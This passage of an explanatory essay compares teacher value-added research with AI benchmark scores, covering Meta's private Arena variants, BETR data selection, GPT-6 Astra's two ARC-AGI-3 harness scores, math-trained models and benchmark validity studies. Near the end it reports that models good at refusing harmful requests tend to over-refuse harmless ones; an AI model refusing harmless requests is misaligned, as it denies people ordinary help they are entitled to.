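The more serious complaint is about how Meta presented the score. Its announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers understandably took the rating to describe the model they could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they revised their policies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the model came out, later said the company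 had fudged the results.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena ahead of the Llama 4 release. They argued that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. This is the selection effect from the previous section, although real variants differ in quality, so some of the advantage from choosing the best would be genuine.

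Singh and colleagues were also concerned about training on the test task. Developers whose models appear often on the Arena can collect more of its prompts, and in one of their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a separate test built from such prompts. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that a developer who chooses to submit more variants is not treating anyone else unfairly. That is a fair defence of access to the site, but a reader who sees one rating still doesn't know how many others the developer discarded.

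### Training data that resembles the benchmarks

*Benchmark-targeted ranking*, or BETR, is a method for choosing pretraining data openly for its similarity to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which came partly out of work at Apple, describes how it works:

1. A program converts benchmark examples and ten million web documents into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
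2. Each benchmark example ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score depends on the best rank that any example gives it.
3. A small classifier learns to predict those scores and applies them to the full collection, of which the researchers normally keep the top 10%.

The researchers used examples only from the benchmarks' training sets, which exist for developers to learn from, and removed passages that overlapped with the test sets. One benchmark had only a test set, so they used a third of it for selection and tested on the rest. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, at about 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so training on them was far from feeding the model the answers.

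Across more than 500 models, BETR matched the accuracy of a strong existing method with a little under half the computing power, and it improved results on nine of ten benchmarks. By the causal criterion, a good part of this is improvement, because the models learned from real documents and could then do more of the tasks. But the models trained towards those ten benchmarks had weaker broad capabilities, so part of the gain was reallocation, of web documents rather than a teacher's lessons.

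The researchers also chose data by similarity to 39 other benchmarks and tested the models on the original ten. These models still matched or beat existing methods, which is hard to explain if they had learned only the format of particular tests. So a developer who uses BETR can honestly say that a model is good at tasks like the targeted ones. To claim that the model is better in general, the developer needs results from tasks outside the target.

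The BETR paper argues that other data selection methods also have targets, because developers keep adjusting them until benchmark scores rise. If so, a developer who discloses a target has been more open than most, and penalizing only that developer would be odd. Disclosure still does not make the model's scores comparable with those of a model whose data was selected for a different target.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

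ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents it as a measure of how efficiently an agent adapts to novel tasks. In September 2026, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A *harness* is the software around a model that determines its inputs, its memory and the tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

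Each headline figure is the best score from six settings for how much reasoning the model does. With the adapter, the setting hardly matters, since even the worst one scored 96.7%. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Most of the gap between the two headline figures therefore comes from the harness.

OpenAI had made the case for such features two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly on the games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products,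 so it regards them as the normal conditions for its models.

This resembles Koretz's exception for an unusual format. A human player remembers the plan behind the last move, so a test that forces a model to reconstruct its plan at each move may underestimate how well the model learns. On this view, the adapter removes an obstacle that has little to do with what the test is meant to measure.

The opposing view is that a harness can supply the ability the test should measure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had evidently done much of the adapting themselves. According to a blog post by the company Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew the line between harnesses custom-made for the benchmark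 and general settings open to every customer.

The adapter is legitimate by that rule, since any developer can use its features and those features contain nothing about the games. The 99.9% score is good evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features, but weaker evidence of what the model can do on its own. ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should succeed with the Standard harness. ARC Prize welcomed Astra's results as meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI.

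The causal definition is of limited help here because its answer depends on the construct. Switching harnesses does not change the model, so the extra 37 points are not an improvement if the construct is the model's ability alone. But if the construct is what the whole system can do for a user, better memory is a real cause of better performance. Both constructs are reasonable, and people who disagree about the 99.9% may have different ones in mind.

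Someone who thinks disclosure is enough can point out that ARC Prize published both scores, with the harness and cost of every run. Its testing policy now also calls for separate, clearly labelled results. An informed reader can see how the model achieved each score and choose the one that suits the question.

People often repeat test scores without saying how they were obtained. The Next Web found that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but the popular comparison credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it. The Next Web had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage without mentioning the harness.

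## Can a teacher or a model really be good at one thing only?

Some teachers and AI models that stand out on only one metric may be much better at that one thing than at anything else. How far this can explain a suspicious profile depends on how uneven real skill gets, which is quite different for teachers and for AI models.

### The same teacher in mathematics and reading

Most American primary-school teachers teach one class every subject, so researchers can compare a teacher's effects on the same pupils in two subjects. Goldhaber, Cowan and Walch (2012), in *Is a Good Elementary Teacher Always Good?*, estimated each teacher's value-added in mathematics and in reading for each year. They used North Carolina records from 1999 to 2005, covering about 734,000 pupils and 21,600 teachers in grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages 8 to 11).

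The two estimates correlated at about 0.6. The underlying skills must be more closely related than that, because noise in either estimate pulls a correlation towards zero. Goldhaber and his co-authors corrected for this as follows:

corrected correlation = covariance of the estimates / (true SD in mathematics × true SD in reading)

To get each true standard deviation (SD), they subtracted the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimates and took the square root. In one version of their model, this reduced the SD from 0.244 to 0.217 in mathematics and from 0.191 to 0.147 in reading, measured in SDs of pupils' test scores. The covariance stayed the same, so dividing it by the smaller SDs raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.90.

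This correction assumes that the noise in the two estimates is unrelated. But if half the class has flu in the week of the tests, both scores suffer, and the teacher's skills in the two subjects will look more alike than they are. So Goldhaber and colleagues also compared mathematics in one year with reading in the next, when the teacher had a new class. The corrected correlation was then only 0.5 to 0.6.

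That lower figure probably exaggerates how narrow teachers' skills are, because a teacher's effectiveness also varies from year to year within a single subject. Earlier studies found uncorrected correlations between consecutive years of about 0.5 in mathematics and 0.3 in reading. In the same version of the North Carolina model, the uncorrected correlation between one year's mathematics and the next year's reading was about 0.35. If we count only what persists between years as stable skill, the stable skills in the two subjects correlate at roughly

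0.35 / √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.90

(This is a rough calculation, since the figures come from different samples.)

A study of another district found a little more room for specialists. Fox's *Playing to Teachers' Strengths* analysed eight years of data on grades 4 and 5 in Miami-Dade County, Florida, where far more pupils came from low-income families than in North Carolina. Fox used a single statistical model to estimate the spread of true teacher effects in both subjects and the correlation between them, without first calculating a noisy score for each teacher. The correlation between a teacher's effects in the two subjects was 0.72. A second method, which calculated those scores and then corrected them for noise, gave 0.67.

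Some of this agreement between subjects could have nothing to do with teaching. If a head teacher always gives the most promising pupils to the same colleague, that colleague will look good in everything. Goldhaber and colleagues tried several checks, such as adding pupils' scores from two years earlier and using only schools where classes looked randomly assigned, and none changed the relationship much. They also found that when teachers moved and a grade gained teachers with better records in reading, its mathematics results improved too. Most of the agreement therefore probably reflects teaching.

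Even at a correlation of 0.7, some teachers will be much better at one subject than the other. Suppose the scores of Teacher D in the invented district contained no noise, so D's true effect was 2.1 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.3 above in reading. Among teachers as good as D at mathematics, about 5% would be no better than D at reading if the correlation were 0.7, and roughly one in 7,500 if it were 0.9. Narrow skill is therefore a plausible explanation for D's scores on Fox's estimate, but a poor one on the highest North Carolina estimate.

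Uneven estimates are much more common than uneven skill. In North Carolina, half of the teachers in the top fifth for mathematics in a given year were also in the top fifth for reading, but about a quarter were in the middle fifth or lower. Many of those gaps were noise. By the earlier formula and the figures above, the gap between a teacher's mathematics and reading estimates in one year has a reliability of about 0.2, so only around a fifth of the variation in such gaps reflects real differences.

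Teaching skill is even less specific to types of pupil. Fox estimated teachers' effects separately for girls and boys, for stronger and weaker pupils, and for several other groups. Within each subject, the correlations between these effects were all above 0.9. A teacher who is good at teaching mathematics should therefore get good results with nearly all kinds of pupils, and a large gain confined to one group would need another explanation.

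### Why specialization did not pay in Houston

If one teacher is better at mathematics and a colleague is better at reading, a school could have each teach their stronger subject to both classes. Fox derived how much this could achieve. Suppose that teachers' skills in the two subjects correlate at r, and that everyone teaches the subject in which they rank higher. The average skill of the people teaching a subject then rises by

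√((1 − r) / π)

standard deviations of teacher effectiveness. At a correlation of 0.72, that is 0.30. A standard deviation of teacher effectiveness is worth about 0.22 standard deviations of pupils' scores in mathematics and 0.14 in reading, so pupils would gain about 0.07 and 0.04.

Real schools have less freedom than this, because a teacher can usually swap only with colleagues in the same grade and school. When Fox simulated such swaps, the gains fell to 0.016 in mathematics and 0.014 in reading. Goldhaber and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found gains of 0.04 and 0.03. Condie, Lefgren and Sims (2014) were more optimistic, arguing in *Teacher heterogeneity, value-added and education policy* that matching teachers to subjects or pupils would probably raise scores more than a feasible policy of dismissing teachers with low value-added.

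The economist Roland Fryer tested teacher specialization in 50 primary schools in Houston, Texas, and reported the results in *The "Pupil" Factory* (2018). Randomly chosen schools rearranged their timetables so that teachers specialized in subjects where they seemed relatively strong, based on value-added and the principal's observations. If anything, pupils' test scores fell. Attendance also fell and behaviour problems increased.

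Fryer's explanation is that a specialist sees more pupils and has less time to get to know each one. In Houston, the specialized teachers reported giving less individual attention, and pupils in special education, who may need it most, did particularly badly. The simulations could not reflect this drawback because they held each teacher's effectiveness fixed after the change. Goldhaber and colleagues had warned that their estimate could be too high or too low, since specialists might also benefit from preparing fewer subjects.

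The schools may also have had trouble identifying each teacher's stronger subject. If only a fifth of the variation in one year's gaps is real, a principal who relies on a single year of value-added will often pick the wrong subject. Several years of data and a good observer would help, but the potential gain was only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, which can easily disappear when every class has to get used to an extra teacher.

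The Houston results are a good reason to doubt specialization as a policy, but they don't show that teachers are equally good at every subject. Teachers can be better at some subjects than others even if the disruption of having them specialize outweighs the benefit.

### Good for test scores, ordinary for everything else

Teachers' effects are much less consistent across different kinds of outcome. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2016) studied about 574,000 ninth-graders in North Carolina, mostly aged 14 or 15, and their English and mathematics teachers. He used test scores and also built a separate index of behaviour from pupils' absences, suspensions, course grades and progress to the next grade. He meant the index to capture qualities that tests measure badly, such as motivation and self-restraint.

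Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour were only weakly correlated (0.22), and the effects on behaviour predicted graduation better. When Jackson considered both together, a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour raised pupils' chance of graduating by 1.47 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores.

Schools could in principle manipulate the behaviour index too, since teachers give the grades. Jackson found similar patterns with pupils' grades in the following year, which the ninth-grade teacher does not control. He still advised against using the behaviour measures directly to evaluate teachers, because teachers could manipulate some of them.

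Research in Los Angeles supports the same conclusion. In *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, Petek and Pope (2023) found only a weak correlation between teacher quality measured by test scores and teacher quality measured by other outcomes. A 2017 dissertation with the same title describes data on more than a million of the city's pupils. Petek and Pope also simulated removing the weakest teachers. Identifying those teachers with both kinds of measure improved most long-term outcomes by over 50% more than using test scores alone.

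The pattern extends to pupils' feelings and their lives outside school. *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* reports that teachers who are good at raising scores are often not equally good at improving pupils' happiness in class or confidence in mathematics. In *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021) linked North Carolina's school records to arrest records. Teachers' effects on test scores correlated with college attendance but were unrelated to whether their pupils were later arrested. Teachers who improved school attendance and reduced suspensions were the ones who reduced arrests.

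These results should make an analyst wary of accusing a teacher of cheating because their pupils have outstanding test scores but average attendance. If we take the correlation of 0.22 at face value and use the normal model from earlier, about 64% of teachers at +3 on test scores would be below +1 on behaviour. We should therefore expect most teachers with exceptional scores to have an ordinary record on behaviour, whether or not they cheated. An ordinary reading score alongside an exceptional mathematics score is more informative, because teachers' effects on the two subjects are much more strongly correlated.

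### How training makes a model uneven

Developers can deliberately make an AI model's abilities far more uneven than any teacher's are likely to be. A language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, a large set of numbers that the model uses for every task. Training in one domain adjusts those numbers to improve results in that domain. Training for mathematics commonly has two stages.

In the first, called *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects problems with worked solutions. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each solution, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. After many thousands of examples, the model tends to write similar solutions to new problems.

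The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns from its own attempts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

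If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model can solve some of the time.

Neither stage rewards the model for knowing history or writing a polite email, so those abilities change only as a side effect. They may improve if they rely on a skill that mathematics also needs, such as checking each step of an argument. They may also get worse, because training alters parameters they depend on. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

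In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a version of this recipe to train a model on mathematics and programming for about $7,800. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first three rows of the table are mathematics contests, and the last is a programming benchmark.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 |
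| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 |

On all three mathematics contests, the trained model beat the original version of DeepSeek R1, which is more than 400 times larger. Its developers acknowledged a considerable gap between small and large models in general knowledge, and they presented the model as a demonstration of what small models can do, not as a product ready for use. (The later VibeThinker-3B, mentioned at the start, belongs to the same family and has a similar profile.)

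The developers also tried to make the model good at mathematics as a whole. They divided the subject into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and saved copies of the model throughout fine-tuning. For each topic, they picked the copy most likely to find at least one correct solution in several attempts. They then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies to make one model, which they trained further with reinforcement learning. We would expect a process like this to produce a real specialist. But all three contests took place before the model came out, so we cannot use the table to rule out contamination.

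### Does mathematics training help with other tasks?

Developers often hope that training a model on mathematics will make it better at reasoning in general. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, comparing more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer those gains to other areas.

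Those models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other tasks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some general abilities.

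A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so it can improve without changing its habits much. Fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source. The researchers found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity and word choice further from the original than reinforcement learning did.

The training method therefore affects how an honest mathematics specialist performs in other subjects. Two developers could train models on the same problems with different methods and get equally strong results in mathematics, but one model might have become worse at answering biology questions. Poor results outside mathematics don't prove that the mathematics score is false, because forgetting can also cause them.

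### A model that only solves grid puzzles

The clearest specialists are models whose developers never claim they can do more than one thing. One is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. On both, it outscored several much larger language models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

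The model starts with a rough answer and repeatedly revises it, keeping some working notes between revisions. It takes in a grid and produces a grid, so it cannot read or answer a question in English. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and these versions solved about 87% and 85% of their test puzzles, respectively. The same basic design could become good at several kinds of puzzle, but each trained version specialized in one.

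The ARC-AGI version would have an impressive score in one column of a general benchmark table and zeros or blanks in the rest. It would be an extreme outlier on one metric, but an honest one. The developer described the model as a puzzle solver and published how it works, so the zeros need no explanation.

A specialist can score unevenly even within its own domain. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder, and the large language models also did far worse on it, so the fall from 45% to 8% is not suspicious by itself. It is more useful to compare a model with others on the same test.

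### How uneven are general models?

Most well-known models are supposed to be good at many things. To find out how their strengths vary, researchers use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

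If two standardized benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the first principal component is the sum of the scores, which separates strong models from weak ones and accounts for 90% of the variation. The other 10% comes from the difference between the scores, which shows which benchmark a model does relatively better on.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to publicly available language models. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first looked like general ability, and the second gave more weight to reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming.

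In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research organization Epoch AI reported that the first component in newer models again looked like general capability. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at *agentic* tasks, which involve many steps and using tools, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fitted this description so well that Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

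Ho and colleagues used the single capability number described earlier to predict a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. Predictions based on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

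General ability explains most of the differences between models, but a single benchmark score can still be a poor measure of it. The figures may also overstate how uniform today's leading models are. These analyses include models from several years, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together. Among models released in the same month, the second component could matter much more.

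Like the residuals discussed earlier, principal components cannot show whether Anthropic made its models better at working with tools or trained them on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. But leaked answers from any one benchmark would not easily explain a pattern shared by several agentic benchmarks, so the pattern is some evidence of a broad strength.

### What a real specialist's scores should look like

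The earlier sum divided a score into shared ability, something specific to the metric, and noise. To tell a specialist from a unit that is good at only one test, an analyst needs to split the middle term:

score = shared ability + skill in the domain + something specific to this test + noise

Skill in mathematics should raise scores on every reasonable mathematics test, while a leaked answer sheet helps only with the test it belongs to. An honest specialist should therefore do well across the domain. The range worked out for Teacher D's score next year also applies to a different mathematics test: D should score 21 again if the part specific to mathematics is all lasting skill in the subject, but only 6.8 if it is all noise or peculiar to the first test. (Two tests of the same subject never agree perfectly, so a modest fall would prove little.)

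The analyst has to decide what counts as the domain before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone defending D could respond to each disappointing result by narrowing the claim, from mathematics to fractions and then to fractions in multiple-choice questions. By that point, D's supposed speciality would be little more than the original test. For a model, the developer's description is a sensible place to start. If a model is advertised as good at competition mathematics, the analyst should test it on several competitions and should not count poor results in medieval history against it.

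A specialist does not have to be equally good at every topic. The teacher who dropped statistics to make time for fractions may teach fractions extremely well, and that skill is real even though it is narrower than "mathematics". If so, the teacher's students should do well on many kinds of fractions questions, including ones that look nothing like those on the usual test. People who have described the teacher as good at mathematics should narrow the description, but they have no reason to call the fractions results false.

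Strong results across a domain don't prove honest specialization either. Someone who leaks one mathematics test might leak others, and training on a common question format can raise a model's scores on every benchmark that uses it. Additional tests are most informative when they come from different sources and measure the same skill in different ways.

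## Do the metrics measure the same thing?

A teacher accused of gaming because pupils excel on one mathematics test but get ordinary results on another can reply that the tests measure different things. The developer of an AI model with one outstanding score can give the same explanation. It is sometimes correct, but anyone can offer it because no two tests are identical. To judge whether it is correct in a particular case, an analyst has to compare results on the two metrics across many other teachers or models.

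*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to check whether different metrics measure the same thing. (Campbell is the psychologist behind Campbell's law.) Measures of the same construct should correlate strongly even when they use different methods (*convergent validity*), and more strongly than measures of different constructs do (*discriminant validity*). A mathematics test that agrees with other mathematics tests, but just as closely with reading tests, has convergent validity but lacks discriminant validity. It may be measuring something broader than mathematics, such as general ability or test-taking skill.

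A researcher can check both properties at once by measuring at least two constructs with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Suppose pupils take a multiple-choice test and a written test in both mathematics and reading. In each set of scores, ability in the subject accounts for 60% of the variance, skill with the format for 20%, and noise for the other 20%. Ability in mathematics and ability in reading correlate at 0.5, and skill with each format is uncorrelated with skill with the other and with both abilities.

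| | Mathematics, multiple-choice | Reading, multiple-choice | Mathematics, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Reading, multiple-choice | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Mathematics, written | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, written | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The others follow from what each pair of tests has in common:

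same subject, different format = 0.60

different subject, same format = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.50

different subject, different format = 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30

These tests pass because two tests of one subject correlate more strongly than any two tests of different subjects. Suppose instead that ability accounts for only 40% of the variance and skill with the format for another 40%. The correlation between two tests of the same subject falls to 0.40, while the correlation between tests of different subjects in the same format rises to 0.60. Each test's reliability is still 0.80, so checking reliability would not reveal that the format now matters as much as the subject.

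A matrix like the second one shows why a metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Two metrics called "mathematics" can measure largely different things, and a "mathematics" metric and a "reading" metric can have more in common with each other than either has with another metric of the same name.

### Two parts of one mathematics test

The two metrics can even come from a single test. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures*, Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues (2006) followed a cohort of pupils in a large American school district through grades 6 to 8. The pupils took the Stanford 9 mathematics test, which has two separately timed parts. Procedures covers computation and rounding, and Problem Solving covers more complex work in areas such as algebra, geometry and statistics. Both are entirely multiple-choice and have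 reliabilities of about 0.9.

Lockwood and colleagues calculated value-added for 37 grade 7 teachers and 34 grade 8 teachers, separately for the Procedures and Problem Solving parts of the test. Because people often argue about which statistical model to use for such estimates, the researchers used four kinds of model, each with five sets of controls for pupils' backgrounds. This gave 20 estimates per teacher for each part.

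The choice of model made little difference. Estimates from the same part of the test usually correlated at above 0.8 across models. Estimates from different parts agreed much less closely even under the same model, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.46 in grade 7 and 0.01 to 0.27 in grade 8. In both grades, the gap between a teacher's two results varied more than overall effectiveness varied from teacher to teacher.

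A district would normally use the total score and never see this disagreement, but the total depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. Lockwood and colleagues tried six weightings, from all Problem Solving to all Procedures, and under each one classified teachers as above average, below average or indistinguishable from average. The classification changed with the weighting for 14 of the 37 teachers in grade 7 and 21 of the 34 in grade 8.

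Some of the disagreement must be noise, but neither timing nor the choice of pupils can explain it, because the same pupils took both parts as sections of one test. If half the variance in each value-added estimate were noise, and the noise in the two estimates were unrelated, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4, which might account for much of the grade 7 result. In grade 8, correcting for the same amount of noise would raise even the highest correlation to only 0.54.

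The rest could mean that some teachers are better at teaching computation than problem-solving. It could also mean that their pupils were taking different courses, in which case the teachers might have no special strength. Lockwood and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from about 70 teachers in one district, where the two parts of the test also agreed less than in the publisher's national sample.

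In their data, individual pupils' scores on the two parts correlated at 0.69 in grade 7 and 0.59 in grade 8, far more than teachers' value-added estimates did. Pupils differ in many ways that help or hurt them on both parts, such as how much mathematics they already knew, and value-added models are designed to remove those differences. A teacher's uneven results can therefore look much stranger than they are when compared with a test publisher's correlations for pupils.

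### Different tests of the same subject

Tests from different publishers can differ in content, format, date and consequences. Papay (2011) compared teachers' value-added on three reading tests taken by the same pupils in one urban district: a high-stakes state test, the Stanford test and the Scholastic Reading Inventory. *Teacher effectiveness on high- and low-stakes tests* (Corcoran, Jennings and Beveridge, 2012) reports that the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. Sass (2008) found a correlation of 0.48 between teachers' value-added on a high-stakes test and a low-stakes test in Florida.

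Papay also found that the date of testing strongly affected how teachers ranked. A gain measured from spring to spring includes the summer before the teacher met the class, while a gain measured from autumn to autumn includes the summer after the school year. Poorer pupils tend to fall behind over the summer, so their teachers' rankings can depend on which summer the gain includes.

Corcoran and colleagues studied Houston, where pupils took the Texas state test and the Stanford test within weeks of each other every spring. Schools and teachers could gain or lose from the state test results. The Stanford test mattered less, although the district used it to help decide which pupils moved up a grade. Corcoran and colleagues estimated the value-added of about 3,700 teachers in grades 4 and 5, using up to eight years of results and only pupils who had taken both tests.

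Teachers' results on the two tests had a correlation of 0.50 in reading and 0.59 in mathematics. The last column of the table shows what such correlations imply for teachers at +3 on one test, under the normal model from earlier.

| Study | Metrics compared | Correlation | Expected share below +1 on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues, grade 7 | Two parts of one mathematics test | 0.24 to 0.46 | 33% to 61% |
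| Lockwood and colleagues, grade 8 | Two parts of one mathematics test | 0.01 to 0.27 | 58% to 83% |
| Papay | Three reading tests | 0.15 to 0.58 | 18% to 71% |
| Sass | High- and low-stakes tests in Florida | 0.48 | 31% |
| Corcoran and colleagues | Two reading tests in Houston | 0.50 | 28% |
| Corcoran and colleagues | Two mathematics tests in Houston | 0.59 | 17% |

The normal model is an approximation, but it fits the less extreme cases that Corcoran and colleagues counted well. Of the teachers in the top fifth on the state reading test, 46% were also in the top fifth on the Stanford test, and just over 15% were in the bottom two fifths. With a correlation of 0.5, the model predicts 43% and 14%.

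Corcoran and colleagues considered why the two tests disagreed, and could rule out timing and differences between the pupils tested as major causes. Both tests were multiple-choice and reliable, with reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.91. If pupils had made less effort on the Stanford test, their scores on it should have been more erratic from year to year, but they were steadier.

Averaging over several years raised the correlations only a little from their single-year values of about 0.47 in reading and 0.53 in mathematics. This comparison slightly understates the role of noise, because averaging also removes good or bad luck that affected both tests. Differences in content probably matter more, but one analysis of the grade 4 mathematics tests found that the Stanford test covered 83% of the Texas standards. The remaining differences in content, differences in how the tests were scaled, and teachers'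 incentives are all possible explanations, but Corcoran and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

The Houston data also fill in most of a real multitrait-multimethod matrix, which resembles the second invented example. Teachers' effects in mathematics and reading correlated at 0.675 on the state test and 0.625 on the Stanford test. Both figures are higher than the correlation between the two tests in either subject. We would expect this pattern if some teachers prepared their pupils specifically for the state test in both subjects, but a disruption in the week of one test could also produce it. The correlation between subjects would be high in any case, because a teacher who is good at teaching mathematics is usually good at teaching reading too.

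Evidence from later years makes the incentive explanation more credible. Corcoran and colleagues estimated that about 60% of a grade 4 teacher's effect on the Stanford test was still visible a year later, compared with only 40% on the state test. Value-added on the Stanford test also carried over better to pupils' later scores on the *state* test. In reading, about 50% of it persisted, compared with 40% of value-added on the state test itself. Larger changes in the state test from grade to grade could explain the first result but would not easily explain the second.

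So a Houston teacher who did well only on the state test could truthfully say that the two tests measured different things. But part of what the state test measured may have been short-lived preparation for that test.

### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. Four groups covered capabilities, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven covered safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks where the models barely differed or the answer format distorted the results. For every pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

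Capability benchmarks in the same group correlated well, but those from different groups often correlated just as well. Only the summarization group was distinct from the others. A model that ranks high on a knowledge benchmark will therefore usually rank high on a reasoning benchmark too.

Desai and colleagues checked this using the models' answers to individual questions. They applied a simpler form of the S-shaped curve from the first section to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the curve once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers left out of the fitting. They scored each version by how often it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

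If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, fitting separate abilities should raise the yardstick most for pairs with one benchmark of each kind. It raised the yardstick by only 0.011 for those pairs, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, knowledge benchmarks are no more distinct from reasoning benchmarks than reasoning benchmarks are from one another.

Safety benchmarks were different, with correlations often close to zero or negative within the groups for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content. Desai and colleagues did not conclude that the benchmarks were badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated kinds of behaviour. Whatever the reason, it is not unusual for a model to score very well on one bias benchmark and poorly on another.

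Over-refusal benchmarks measure how well a model avoids turning down harmless requests. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these benchmarks, presumably because a cautious model refuses more requests of both kinds. A high score on one group of metrics and a low score on the other is therefore normal, and an analyst who expected them to rise together because both relate to safety would flag many honest models.

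The way a benchmark is built also affected the rankings. Some bias benchmarks have separate sections on gender and race. A model's rank on the gender section of one benchmark predicted its rank on the race section of the same benchmark better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender section. The Houston results showed the same pattern for tests, with mathematics and reading as the sections.

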